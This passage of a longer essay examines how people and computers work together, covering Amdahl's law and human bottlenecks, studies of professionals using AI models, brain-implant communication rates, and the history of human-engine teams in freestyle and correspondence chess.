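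*From AGI to ASI* compares such savings to owning more hardware. If compute grows fivefold in a year and each unit of it achieves 2.7 times as much, the year's progress is equivalent to having about 13 times the hardware. This multiplication needs care because, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), most improvements in AI algorithms so far have worked best at large scale, so a developer whose hardware stopped growing would get less out of them. The chess program on the 1994 PC suggests that this isn't true of every field. For AI models, this reliance on scale supports Vinge's claim that progress depends on hardware, even though hardware isn't the only cause.

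### A ten-hour task with two human hours

Suppose the hardware keeps improving but an engineer using it doesn't change, and that designing a pump takes them ten hours. The computer calculates for eight hours. For the other two, it waits while the engineer chooses criteria and judges designs. Those two hours consist of human-limited steps, which only the person does and which faster hardware doesn't shorten.

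If a ten-hour task takes two hours of an engineer's work and eight hours of computing, a computer ten times faster does its part in 0.8 hours. The whole task then takes 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times faster. Even an infinitely fast computer would leave the engineer's two hours, so no hardware can make the task more than five times faster.

This is an example of Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about calculations that extra processors can only partly speed up. If h is the human-limited share of the original time, and the computer becomes k times faster, then

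speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/h. For Licklider's work, h = 0.15, so the limit is about seven.

The limit changes if the computer takes over one of the engineer's two hours of work. For example, it might learn to recognise designs that nobody could clean. The next table assumes that this work would take the computer an hour at its original speed.

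| Speed of the computer | Time with two human hours | Speed-up | Time with one human hour | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 hours | 1 | 10 hours | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 2.8 hours | 3.6 | 1.9 hours | 5.3 |
| 100 times faster | 2.08 hours | 4.8 | 1.09 hours | 9.2 |
| No limit | 2 hours | 5 | 1 hour | 10 |

A tenfold increase in computer speed achieves more when the task needs one hour of the person's work than infinite speed does when it needs two. Once the computer is fairly fast, its capability matters more than its speed. More speed brings the pair closer to the limit set by the person's part of the work, while a more capable model can raise that limit. A faster interface could also raise it if the engineer spends much of their time typing and reading.

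*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes a project in which some steps were limited by how fast people could work. The researchers used GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, to construct a counterexample in the theory of AdaBoost, a machine-learning method. The model took nearly 36 minutes on average to respond when asked to verify the argument, and faster hardware would shorten that. But its checks missed some errors, so the researchers had to review the long, intricate argument themselves, which they called "extremely tedious". They concluded that AI had mostly shifted their effort from generating arguments to verifying them.

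People may use a faster computer to take on a larger problem rather than to finish sooner, as the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988. If the engineer keeps to a ten-hour day, the tenfold-faster computer can do in its eight hours what used to take 80. Amdahl's law doesn't limit this, provided that two hours of judgement are still enough. Two hours may be enough if the engineer reads only the designs that the program ranks highest, though the best of them will be only modestly better than before.

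*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues that two hours usually won't be enough, because human effort grows with the size of the task. An AI agent can't guess everything its user wants, and some of its decisions are wrong, so a job with twice as many decisions needs about twice as much instruction, checking and correction. In Liang's simulation, a more capable agent that caught most of its own errors reduced human effort from 0.84 units per decision to 0.36, but the total effort still doubled when the task doubled in size.

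The simulation's result follows from its assumption that every decision has a fixed chance of needing a person. Liang acknowledges that the result is "essentially bookkeeping" and lists ways it could fail. Automatic tests could replace human checks, one high-level instruction could settle many decisions, or the agent could learn what the user wants as it works.

The effort per decision can also fall a lot. If each step of a job succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a job of 100 steps succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. By Liang's arithmetic, a user who wants at least an 80 per cent chance of no error between checks has to check every 22 steps. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the user can check every 223. Effort still grows in proportion to the task, but somebody with one pump to design cares more that it is a tenth of what it was.

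### When the person becomes the scarce factor

Amdahl's law assumes that the person and the computer each have a fixed part of the job. Economists often use a more general formula, in which one can partly make up for a shortage of the other:

Y = (aH^r + (1 − a)C^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is output, H is the person's contribution, C is the computer's, and a is the weight on H. The number r, which can't be more than 1, describes how easily one contribution can replace the other, usually measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). The elasticity is 1/2 when r = −1, a value that *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses for technology and human skills that depend strongly on each other. It is 2 when r = 0.5, where the computer can replace the person fairly easily.

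In the next table, H stays at 1, a is 0.5, and only the computer improves. The person's share is the term aH^r as a percentage of the sum inside the brackets.

| Computer, C | Output with r = −1 | Share of the person's term | Output with r = 0.5 | Share of the person's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 4.33 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 30.25 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 99.9% | 266 | 3% |

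With r = −1, the formula becomes 2C/(C + 1), which never exceeds 2 however large C grows, because the person's contribution limits output. At C = 100, doubling the computer's contribution raises output by half a per cent, while doubling the person's nearly doubles it. With r = 0.5, output keeps rising as C grows, and doubling the person's contribution at C = 100 adds only 8 per cent.

Amdahl's law is the case r = −1, where a is the human-limited share of the time. With a = 0.2 and C = 10, the formula gives 3.6, the same speed-up as in the ten-hour task.

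The computer's share also depends heavily on r. At C = 100 with r = 0.5, the computer alone would produce 25 and the person alone 0.25, so the computer's Shapley value is 27.5 out of 30.25, or 91 per cent. With r = −1, neither produces anything alone, so each gets half, however powerful the computer becomes.

Some economists call the case where r is below zero a case of weak links, because the worst part of a process then limits the whole. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the US economy on this assumption. They estimate that, within individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. They conclude that automation helps mainly by moving more and more tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. The same thing happens when the computer takes over one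 of the engineer's two hours.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth won't speed up much until machines take over the vast majority of such weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his observation that a modern desk has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Software development may be a current example, since AI has increased the amount of code programmers write much more than the amount of software they release.

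These comparisons fit the case r = −1 well, but they describe people and computers so far. If a computer learns to choose the matrix as well as invert it, r will no longer be −1 for that pair, or the person's weight a will fall. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts the work on weak links with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the tasks quickly enough. The weak-link argument therefore applies more strongly to faster hardware than to more capable AI.

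### When a better computer makes the pair worse

In both formulas, a better computer never reduces output, and neither does adding a person, but real pairs are less reliable. Merali's experiment also included more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who did professional tasks either alone or with one of 13 AI models. On analytical and writing tasks, their average grade was 4.3 out of 7 with AI and 3.5 without it. But the grade was about the same whichever model they used, even though the grades for the models' own work rose steadily with training compute. People improved weaker models' drafts but made the best models' drafts worse.

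Merali also estimated that ten times the training compute reduced the time people took by about 6 per cent. By that estimate, a thousandfold increase would reduce it by about a sixth. The estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero. Merali attributed 56 per cent of the time saved from newer models to compute and 44 per cent to better algorithms, but this split depends on the same estimate.

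The flat grades may not hold generally, because participants could use only a basic chat interface and the tasks took about 26 minutes on average. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, found that ten times the compute made the translators 12 per cent faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

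People may fail to benefit from a better computer because they misjudge how good it is. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a person who sets up each project, lets an AI attempt it, and then decides how long to review the result. Longer review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects.

Suppose that setting up a project takes an hour, and an hour of review has a 63 per cent chance of fixing a failed attempt. In ten hours, a person without useful AI can complete 3.2 projects successfully, on average, by reviewing each one for a little over an hour. An AI that gets 26 per cent of projects right raises this to 3.7, if the person knows how accurate it is and cuts the review to about 40 minutes. If the person thinks it gets half of them right, skipping review appears to be the best plan. The person then gets through ten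 projects, but only 2.6 succeed, fewer than the person would complete alone.

If the AI kept improving, the results would recover. With an AI that was always right, all ten projects would succeed, and the hour of setup would be the only limit. In Qi and Wang's model, a person who judges the AI correctly always gains from a better one. Someone who underrates it also gains, but more slowly. They give several reasons why people may not learn to judge it correctly, including that new models arrive before users get to know the old ones.

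*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies how people can count the same evidence twice when they use an AI's answer, even if they know exactly how accurate the AI is. This happens when a person already has some of the AI's evidence but treats its answer as an independent opinion. The paper defines the overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

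Combining a human and a computer can be very valuable when they use separate evidence. Suppose that one patient in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy patients. If one flags a patient and the other hasn't been consulted, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5 per cent. If both flag the patient on separate evidence, the chance is 83 per cent. But if both have only looked at the same X-ray, the second flag adds little, and a doctor who still assumes 83 per cent will treat many healthy people.

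The engineer could make the same mistake when estimating how long a seal will last. Suppose the engineer and the AI have the same general knowledge, worth as much as four test reports, and the engineer has also read four actual reports. The AI has read some reports too, and gives the engineer its average. The table gives the expected squared error of each estimate, on a scale where relying on a single report would give an error of 1.

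| Reports the AI has read | Reports both have read | Engineer alone | AI alone | Pair, counting shared reports twice | Pair, counting each report once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.071 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.065 | 0.059 |

When the AI has two reports, both of which the engineer has already read, it makes the engineer's estimate worse. When it has eight, the pair does better than either member alone, even though the pair counts two reports twice. When it has twelve, the AI does better alone than with the engineer. The automation point is the level of ability above which the computer does better alone than with the person. It is a little over ten reports when a quarter of the AI's evidence overlaps with the engineer's.

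The effect of improving the AI depends on the overlap. When the overlap is below a half, the pair outperforms both members until the AI reaches the automation point. When it is somewhat above a half, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, a better one helps, and a very good one performs better alone than with the person. Above a higher threshold, which is three quarters in the engineer's case, the pair never outperforms both members, and the best choice switches from the engineer alone to the AI alone once the AI is better.

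Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays about the same as AI improves, because a better model takes more evidence from the same sources and the person already knows a roughly constant share of it. If people also keep double-counting that shared evidence, the harm eventually outweighs what they add. Amin and colleagues therefore call automation "ultimately unavoidable" when AI improves and people's use of it doesn't. In the last column of the table, where the engineer counts every report once, the pair still does better than the AI with 12 reports, because the engineer has read one that the AI hasn't. Training people to notice shared evidence would therefore raise the automation point, and so would designing AI systems to report only what their users don't already know.

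However, "unavoidable" is right only if the AI can keep finding evidence. In Amin and colleagues' set-up, the AI can draw only on a limited pool of sources, which may not include some of what the person knows. Faster hardware helps an AI read only what somebody has recorded. If the AI can never find more than eight reports, the engineer still improves on its estimate, even while counting two of them twice.

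## Brain implants and the speed of the link between person and machine

A brain-computer interface might help the engineer type instructions or read reports faster, which a faster computer doesn't do. Most people who have an interface today are paralysed, but some companies that make these devices also hope to make healthy people more capable.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, says on its website that it wants to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs today and "unlock human potential tomorrow". *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), quotes a reason Musk gave. He wants people to be "symbiotic with AI", and thinks they "have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow. Merge Labs, a newer company, aims in the long term to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. OpenAI's announcement of its stake in the company,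 *Investing in Merge Labs*, claims that technology becomes more powerful each time people gain "a more direct way to express intent".

These statements assume that the link limits the pair. This was probably true of Licklider's commander, who waited more than a week for a printout. It's less obviously true of somebody who can already talk to an AI agent.

Vinge was more cautious in 1993. He thought direct links to the brain were feasible at low speeds, because people learn so flexibly that the electrodes might not need to reach exactly the right neurons. He wrote that even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke victims who would otherwise have to work through menus. Plugging into the optic nerve might allow about 1 million bits per second, but engineers would have to understand the fine structure of vision and place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. Adding new paths to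 the brain would be far harder than using the existing ones. Vinge suggested having the electrodes in place while the brain was forming, and proposed trying this on animal embryos.

His figure for the optic nerve is still reasonable. *The restless brain* also gives about a million bits per second, while Zheng and Meister put the nerve's maximum capacity nearer 100 million. These figures don't measure what a person could do with that much information.

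### How to count bits

One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among four such options carries two bits, among eight carries three, and among N carries log₂ N. Dividing the number of bits by the time the choice takes gives a rate in bits per second.

One kind of brain-computer interface shows its user a flashing grid of 36 symbols and detects the brain's response when the symbol the user wants flashes. According to *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, a correct selection carries log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits, and takes at least 1.5 seconds. The user therefore can't send more than about 3.4 bits per second.

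That calculation treats all 36 symbols as equally likely, which they aren't in English. After "the pump is too expensi", for example, the next letter is obvious. English carries only about one bit per character because so much of it is predictable. An expert typist who types 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, produces ten characters a second, or about 10 bits per second.

Tests of cursor control usually give people random targets, so each selection counts as a full choice among all the targets. At 10 bits per second, someone choosing from 36 keys selects 1.9 keys per second. If those keys spell English, the person writes about 23 words a minute, and the text carries only 1.9 bits per second. A cursor user who scores 10 bits per second on random targets therefore writes much more slowly than a typist whose English text carries 10 bits per second.

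Scores also depend on the test. With a mouse, Neuralink's engineers score about 10 bits per second on the company's grid task, while participants in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* averaged between 4.8 and 6.4 on other pointing tasks.

### The estimate of 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister collected measurements of this kind from nearly a century of research and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Meister explained the figure to The Transmitter by asking how many different strings of letters a typist could type in the next second. There are about 1,000, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10, which gives about 10 bits for that second.

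Musk would presumably argue that typing is slow because fingers are slow. To test this, Zheng and Meister looked at people who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. One record-holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has around 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second, during a phase that needs little movement. Competitors also tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If their hands were the main limit, they should spend much longer turning it.

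Memory contests give similar results. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5. The senses gather far more, around a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister can't explain why so little of this affects behaviour, but they note that people seem to follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

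The figure of about 10 bits per second is loose. Zheng and Meister's table gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages. It also gives 13 for listening to English, so some of the spread probably comes from different ways of counting. *Vision* (2025) reports that people can recognise about 40 bits per second of the roughly one megabyte per second that the retina sends to the brain. The difference between 10 and 40 matters for estimating how fast people can read, but even 40 doesn't support the idea that the mind could use a link thousands of times faster.

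Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and say he "could just use a telephone". By their count, Vinge's 100 bits per second for stroke victims would have been ten times as fast as a healthy typist.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, summarise a published comment in which Sauerbrei and a colleague add that this unconscious control engages most of the neurons in the nervous system. Sauerbrei called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and the unconscious signals matter less for an implant meant to help an engineer think than for one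 that moves a robotic leg.

A more awkward objection is that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies on tasks someone else chose. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that people might have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that no such test would reveal, and says its size is still an empirical question. The cube and card results are evidence against a very fast stream, but they involve memorising, which isn't the same as planning.

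In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics, another implant company, agrees that extra sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster. Unlike Musk, he defends fast links on other grounds. He imagines a carnival game in which players throw a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each decision carries one bit of information. A paralysed player could send that decision over a very slow link and let a robot throw the ball, but would miss nearly everything that makes the game fun. Angle also notes that a device may have to record far more than it sends on, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a licence plate.

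### What implants have achieved

In March 2026, the BrainGate research group announced results from an implant that lets people type by trying to move their fingers. Electrodes record activity in the part of the brain that controls movement, software works out which keys the fingers would have pressed, and a language model corrects the text. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the faster of two participants reached 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences. The accuracy figure includes the language model's corrections, so it measures the person and computer together.

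Implants can also decode attempted speech. Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes a Stanford study of one woman with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis. She communicated much faster than the BrainGate typists, but Live in the Future gives a word error rate of 23.8 per cent with a large vocabulary.

Most of Neuralink's results are for moving a cursor. In 2017, three people using earlier implants at Stanford reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that the company's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, reached 4.6 bits per second in his first research session and 8.0 later.

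Between those two scores, some of the implant's threads pulled out of his brain, leaving fewer working electrodes, and his daily best fell to about 2. Neuralink's engineers brought it back to around 8 by improving the interface and the software that interprets the signals. Musk said that only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes were working. More electrodes might still have helped, but the engineers roughly quadrupled his score without adding any.

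By January 2026, Neuralink had 21 participants. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), a fan site's account of the company's update, says several of them had passed the 8 to 10 bits per second typical of able-bodied people using a mouse. It also reports typing at 40 words a minute and a goal of 140.

The table compares the writing and speech results with what people do without implants. The rates count each character as one bit and ignore errors, which makes the speech implant look better than it is.

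| | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing implant, faster participant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Stanford speech implant | 62 | 5.2 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal | 140 | 12 |
| Comfortable pace for a spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |

Even Neuralink's target speed is slower than ordinary talking. These devices have come closest to beating a healthy body on cursor scores, where the margin is small.

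The implants can still help people who cannot use their hands. Before his implant, Arbaugh used a mouth-held stylus that a caregiver had to put in place and that kept him from speaking normally. The benefit depends on what else a person can do. The faster BrainGate typist had a spinal cord injury and could still speak, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. If that person can dictate at 160 words a minute, dictation is about seven times faster than the implant. The other participant, who had ALS and could not speak, typed more slowly but probably had much more to gain.

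All these devices read from the brain, and writing to it has been much less successful. Some companies implanted electrodes in the eyes of blind people and stimulated the nerve cells with signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work, every recipient was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. Neuralink is developing its own vision implant, Blindsight, which IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment* still described as a future product in January 2026.

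One result does exceed the rate of human speech. In *SONIC*, researchers played rapid sequences of tones to sheep and used a Paradromics implant to identify the tones from brain activity. They recovered more than 200 bits per second, twice Vinge's figure for stroke victims. But the information came from sounds the sheep heard, and the sheep didn't have to decide anything, so the experiment shows how much an implant can read but not how fast an animal can produce information worth reading.

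Jiang makes the same distinction for people. The number of signals a device can record, the number of brain states a computer can decode from them, and how much a person can choose and confirm as their own message may grow at different rates. A speech implant might pick up a word that the user is silently reading, or one they considered and rejected. As it gets better at detecting such words, the user has more to confirm or discard.

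### Bostrom's objections

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to lead to superintelligence. *SRG 4* summarises his reasons. Implants carry substantial health risks, eyes and ears are hard to improve on, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. He also thought that "downloading" thoughts from one brain to another was infeasible, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

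The health risks may be the easiest of these problems to solve. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* explains that deep electrodes can damage brain tissue and cause scarring, which weakens the signals over time. Merge Labs hopes to reach many parts of the brain without major surgery. If it succeeds, healthy people will have less reason to refuse an implant, but the implant will still have to offer them some benefit.

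Bostrom's point about eyes and ears is strongest for information entering the brain. A healthy engineer's eyes already deliver far more than the engineer can take in, so a second route wouldn't obviously help. Hands and voices carry much less, so OpenAI's claim about expressing intent is more plausible than a claim about absorbing knowledge would be. But if thinking and moving run at similar speeds, as the cube-solvers suggest, bypassing the hands can't speed up the process much.

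The evidence for a bottleneck inside the brain is better now than when Bostrom wrote. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit that neural engineering may never get past. Jiang expects real gains at first, from bypassing damaged nerves and reducing errors, and then smaller and smaller ones.

Jiang also doubts that an implant could write skills into the brain. A pattern of brain activity copied from a pianist would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles and previous experience, and riding a bicycle depends on constantly correcting small errors of balance. Stimulation might help people learn such skills faster, but they would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge into the brain.

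Evidence is mixed on whether brains share a common format for concepts. Xie and Alanwar cite a study which found that, among 100 people, common nouns such as "penguin" have between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings, and that each person assumes others share their version. They also cite a study in which the brain activity of English, Chinese and French speakers fitted a single conceptual space when they heard the same story. Brains may therefore be similar enough for a computer to translate the gist of a thought between them, but not its details.

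Bostrom's objection is weaker for one person with one computer, because the computer can learn that person's patterns. BrainGate's software did this from 30 sentences, but it only had to recognise attempts to press a key, and an engineer's idea of a good pump is much harder to recognise. For the computer to send such an idea to the person, the brain would also have to learn what the signals mean. Vinge was counting on people's ability to learn, but learning takes time even with a fast link.

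### Choosing a plan and checking it

Suppose an AI agent designs 1,000 pumps overnight and the engineer picks one. That choice carries about 10 bits, so it takes roughly a second at Zheng and Meister's rate. Choosing from a million designs would take about two seconds. The engineer can make either choice by typing a short number.

A more capable computer often needs fewer bits from the person. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person telling a robot, "Siri: sip beer." The robot knows where the beer is and how to lift it, so it doesn't need instructions for every joint. Jiang notes that people often communicate this way, because a short sentence can convey a lot to someone who shares the speaker's background. A slow link can be enough to direct a computer that does most of the thinking.

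The engineer's difficulty is knowing which pump design to pick. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes a 1952 experiment in which the psychologist W. E. Hick measured how quickly people respond when they have several options. Their reaction time grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options, so they handled information at a constant rate. But people in such experiments see a signal that tells them which response is correct, and the engineer has no such signal for the best pump.

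The agent might narrow the 1,000 designs down to eight and write a 5,000-word report on each. Xie and Alanwar give an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, so reading all eight reports would take about 2 hours and 50 minutes. At one bit per character, the engineer would take in around 200,000 bits to send back the three that identify the chosen design. An implant that transmitted the decision instantly would save less than a second. Nearly all the time goes to reading and judging the reports, and both steps are limited by the speed of the human.

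An implant that wrote to the brain would help only if the engineer could understand a report faster through it than by reading. None of the results so far suggest this is possible. The agent could instead write shorter reports, which would save hours without surgery, but the engineer would have to trust it not to leave out important problems, such as the seal that nobody can clean.

Reading from the brain might help a little with checking. Jiang lists attention, fatigue and error signals among the things a better implant could detect. With such an implant, the agent might notice that the engineer had doubts about page four and start looking for the problem before the engineer said anything, though the engineer would still have to read the page first.

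A fast link is more useful when the engineer has to explain something the computer can't guess. A 1,000-word brief takes about 45 minutes to write at the BrainGate participant's top speed, 20 minutes at an average typist's speed and 8 minutes at an expert's. For somebody who can't speak or use their hands, a better implant could save more than half an hour on every brief. An engineer who can dictate the brief in six minutes could save at most those six minutes, and will probably spend longer than that working out what to ask for.

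## The record of human-computer teams in chess

It is easier to compare a person, a program and the two together in chess than in engineering, where people disagree about what makes a good pump. A person, an engine (a program that chooses chess moves) and a person using an engine can all play the same opponents and be rated on a single scale. Engines have improved steadily for decades, by roughly 70 rating points for each doubling of compute, while people have changed much less. Chess therefore shows what happens to one kind of joint entity as its computer goes from being the weaker partner to being much the stronger.

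### Advanced and freestyle chess

Vinge suggested in 1993 that organisers admit human-computer teams to some chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everybody, but he saw little work on how a person could use such a program to play even better. He hoped team events would help intelligence amplification as much as admitting computers to tournaments had helped AI.

Five years later, in June 1998, Garry Kasparov tried something similar in León, Spain. He was then the world's top player, though he had lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. He played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, with each man using a computer, and the match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. In a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov wrote that the machines had cancelled out his usual advantage in calculating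 tactics. Six games are too few to prove this, but it fits the later finding that GPT-4o narrowed the gap between people answering test questions. The match couldn't show complementarity, because no engine played alone.

In 2005, the chess website Playchess held an online "freestyle" tournament. Anybody could enter, with any number of people and computers on a team. The prize money attracted several groups of grandmasters. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, also took part, and Kasparov wrote that it was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop.

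The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with ordinary club ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three computers at once and were good at getting their engines to search important positions more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer and, more surprisingly, a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

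One tournament is weak evidence for that conclusion. If eight equally good teams reach a knockout stage, each has a one in eight chance of winning, and people could have drawn an interesting lesson from a win by most of them. The amateurs' three computers may also have given them more compute than some of their opponents had. Testing the conclusion would have required giving the grandmasters the amateurs' process, or giving the amateurs the grandmasters' computers. But the result does show that a team without anyone good at chess could win if its members were good at using engines.

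In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) treat advanced chess and freestyle chess as different kinds of system. In advanced chess, one player uses an engine as an extension of their own analysis, which is close to Clark and Chalmers's picture of an extended mind. A freestyle team is closer to a group, because it organises several people and engines that keep separate roles. Ciancarini and Pareschi add that players in advanced chess may not have achieved the integration the format was designed for, and may simply have consulted the computer and then decided alone.

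Engines playing alone soon became stronger freestyle opponents. According to Kevin Kelly's book *The Inevitable* (2016), they won 42 games at the Freestyle Battle of 2014, and human-computer teams won 53. These totals mean little without the number of games each group played and the hardware it used, though people have quoted them as evidence that teams were still better.

Ozymandias, a regular freestyle player, described the top level of these events in a forum post (*Draws are getting cheaper, are 15W enough?*). Ozymandias had stopped losing by 2012, apart from one game in 2014. In a later event, the top 20 entrants drew more than 99 per cent of their games. Ozymandias's entry, which Ozymandias counts among the engines, went unbeaten with a desktop computer using nearly 200 watts and a private database of openings. Ozymandias later went unbeaten again at a faster pace, with a low-power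 laptop and some public opening books.

An engine with good openings no longer needed human help to avoid losing to a human-computer team. This didn't mean it could beat such teams, and someone still had to choose the openings.

### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players take days or weeks over a move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) normally allows 50 days for every ten moves in its world championship finals, and players may use any engine they like. A final usually has 17 players who each play 16 games, for a total of 136 games.

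Correspondence players used to win often. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) notes that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with a score of +12, meaning twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards, who later became the 32nd champion, won a strong event himself in 1996 with +9. The engines on sale at the time were too weak to make much difference. Edwards has since checked his old games with modern engines and found serious errors in nearly all of them.

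As engines improved, Edwards could still win by finding things they missed. In one game, a book and the engines of the time both recommended a move that left White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a certain draw, because Black could block every way forward on the dark squares. He chose a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, the Russian correspondence champion, he played a new twelfth move that he had prepared beforehand. The move appeared to lose a piece in a quick engine search, and only a deeper search showed why it worked. Edwards called it "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

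Edwards's opponents were also people using engines, so these wins show that it mattered which person was using the computer. They look like complementarity, but we can't tell from them how an engine alone would have done against him.

In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Wolff Morrow, then ninth among American correspondence players, described a similar way of working. He played out the engine's suggestions, judged the resulting positions, and went back to look for alternatives. He listed possible moves by type (only pawn moves, then only knight moves) and made the engine analyze ideas that neither he nor the engine had examined. He said that the engine's highest-rated move was not always the best, and that someone who merely copied the engine could reach a fairly good rating but not a top one. Morrow was still using the computer he'd had since 2008, so the newest hardware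 can't explain his rating.

Morrow also thought that engines based on neural networks, which learn to judge positions from games, could not catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases. Five years later, by contrast, Edwards blamed the new neural-network engines for making wins so rare. But draws were common before those engines arrived. In the forum thread *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, Branko Radovanovic put the earlier draw rate in top-level play at significantly above 90 per cent.

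Wins quickly disappeared from the championship finals. The scores for 2009 and 2015 come from the ICCF's results tables, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*.

| Final | Year it began | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965 | The champion had twelve more wins than losses |
| 24th | 2009 | The champion won 6 of 16 games |
| 29th | 2015 | The champion won 3 of 16 games |
| 32nd | 2020 | The champion won 2 of 16 games, neither by outplaying anyone |
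| 33rd | 2022 | Ten joint champions won 1 game each, against a player who had died |
| 34th | 2024 | None in the 54% of games finished by August 2026 |

Edwards won the 32nd final with a score of +2. One win came from a clerical error, probably an opponent entering the wrong move. The other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). The article reports just one ordinary win in the other 120 games, by Sergey Osipov against Thomas Schwetlick.

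Edwards's own game against Osipov is his best example of a person seeing further than an engine. An engine looks ahead a limited distance, so a plan whose benefits come later than that doesn't affect its choice of move. Edwards had a locked position in which neither side could easily attack, and he wanted to make Osipov push one pawn three squares, after which he expected to overwhelm Black's position. He needed 37 moves of manoeuvring to bring about the first push. He believed he could force the second, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules then allow a draw. He tried another way, and the game ended in a draw on move 119, so a plan that may well have been beyond any engine of the time scored no more than a quick draw would have.

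The federation's figures for the next two finals are starker. The 33rd had 126 draws and ten wins (Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, and the ten players credited with them shared the title. The other six drew all their games, including those against Dronov, and finished half a point behind.

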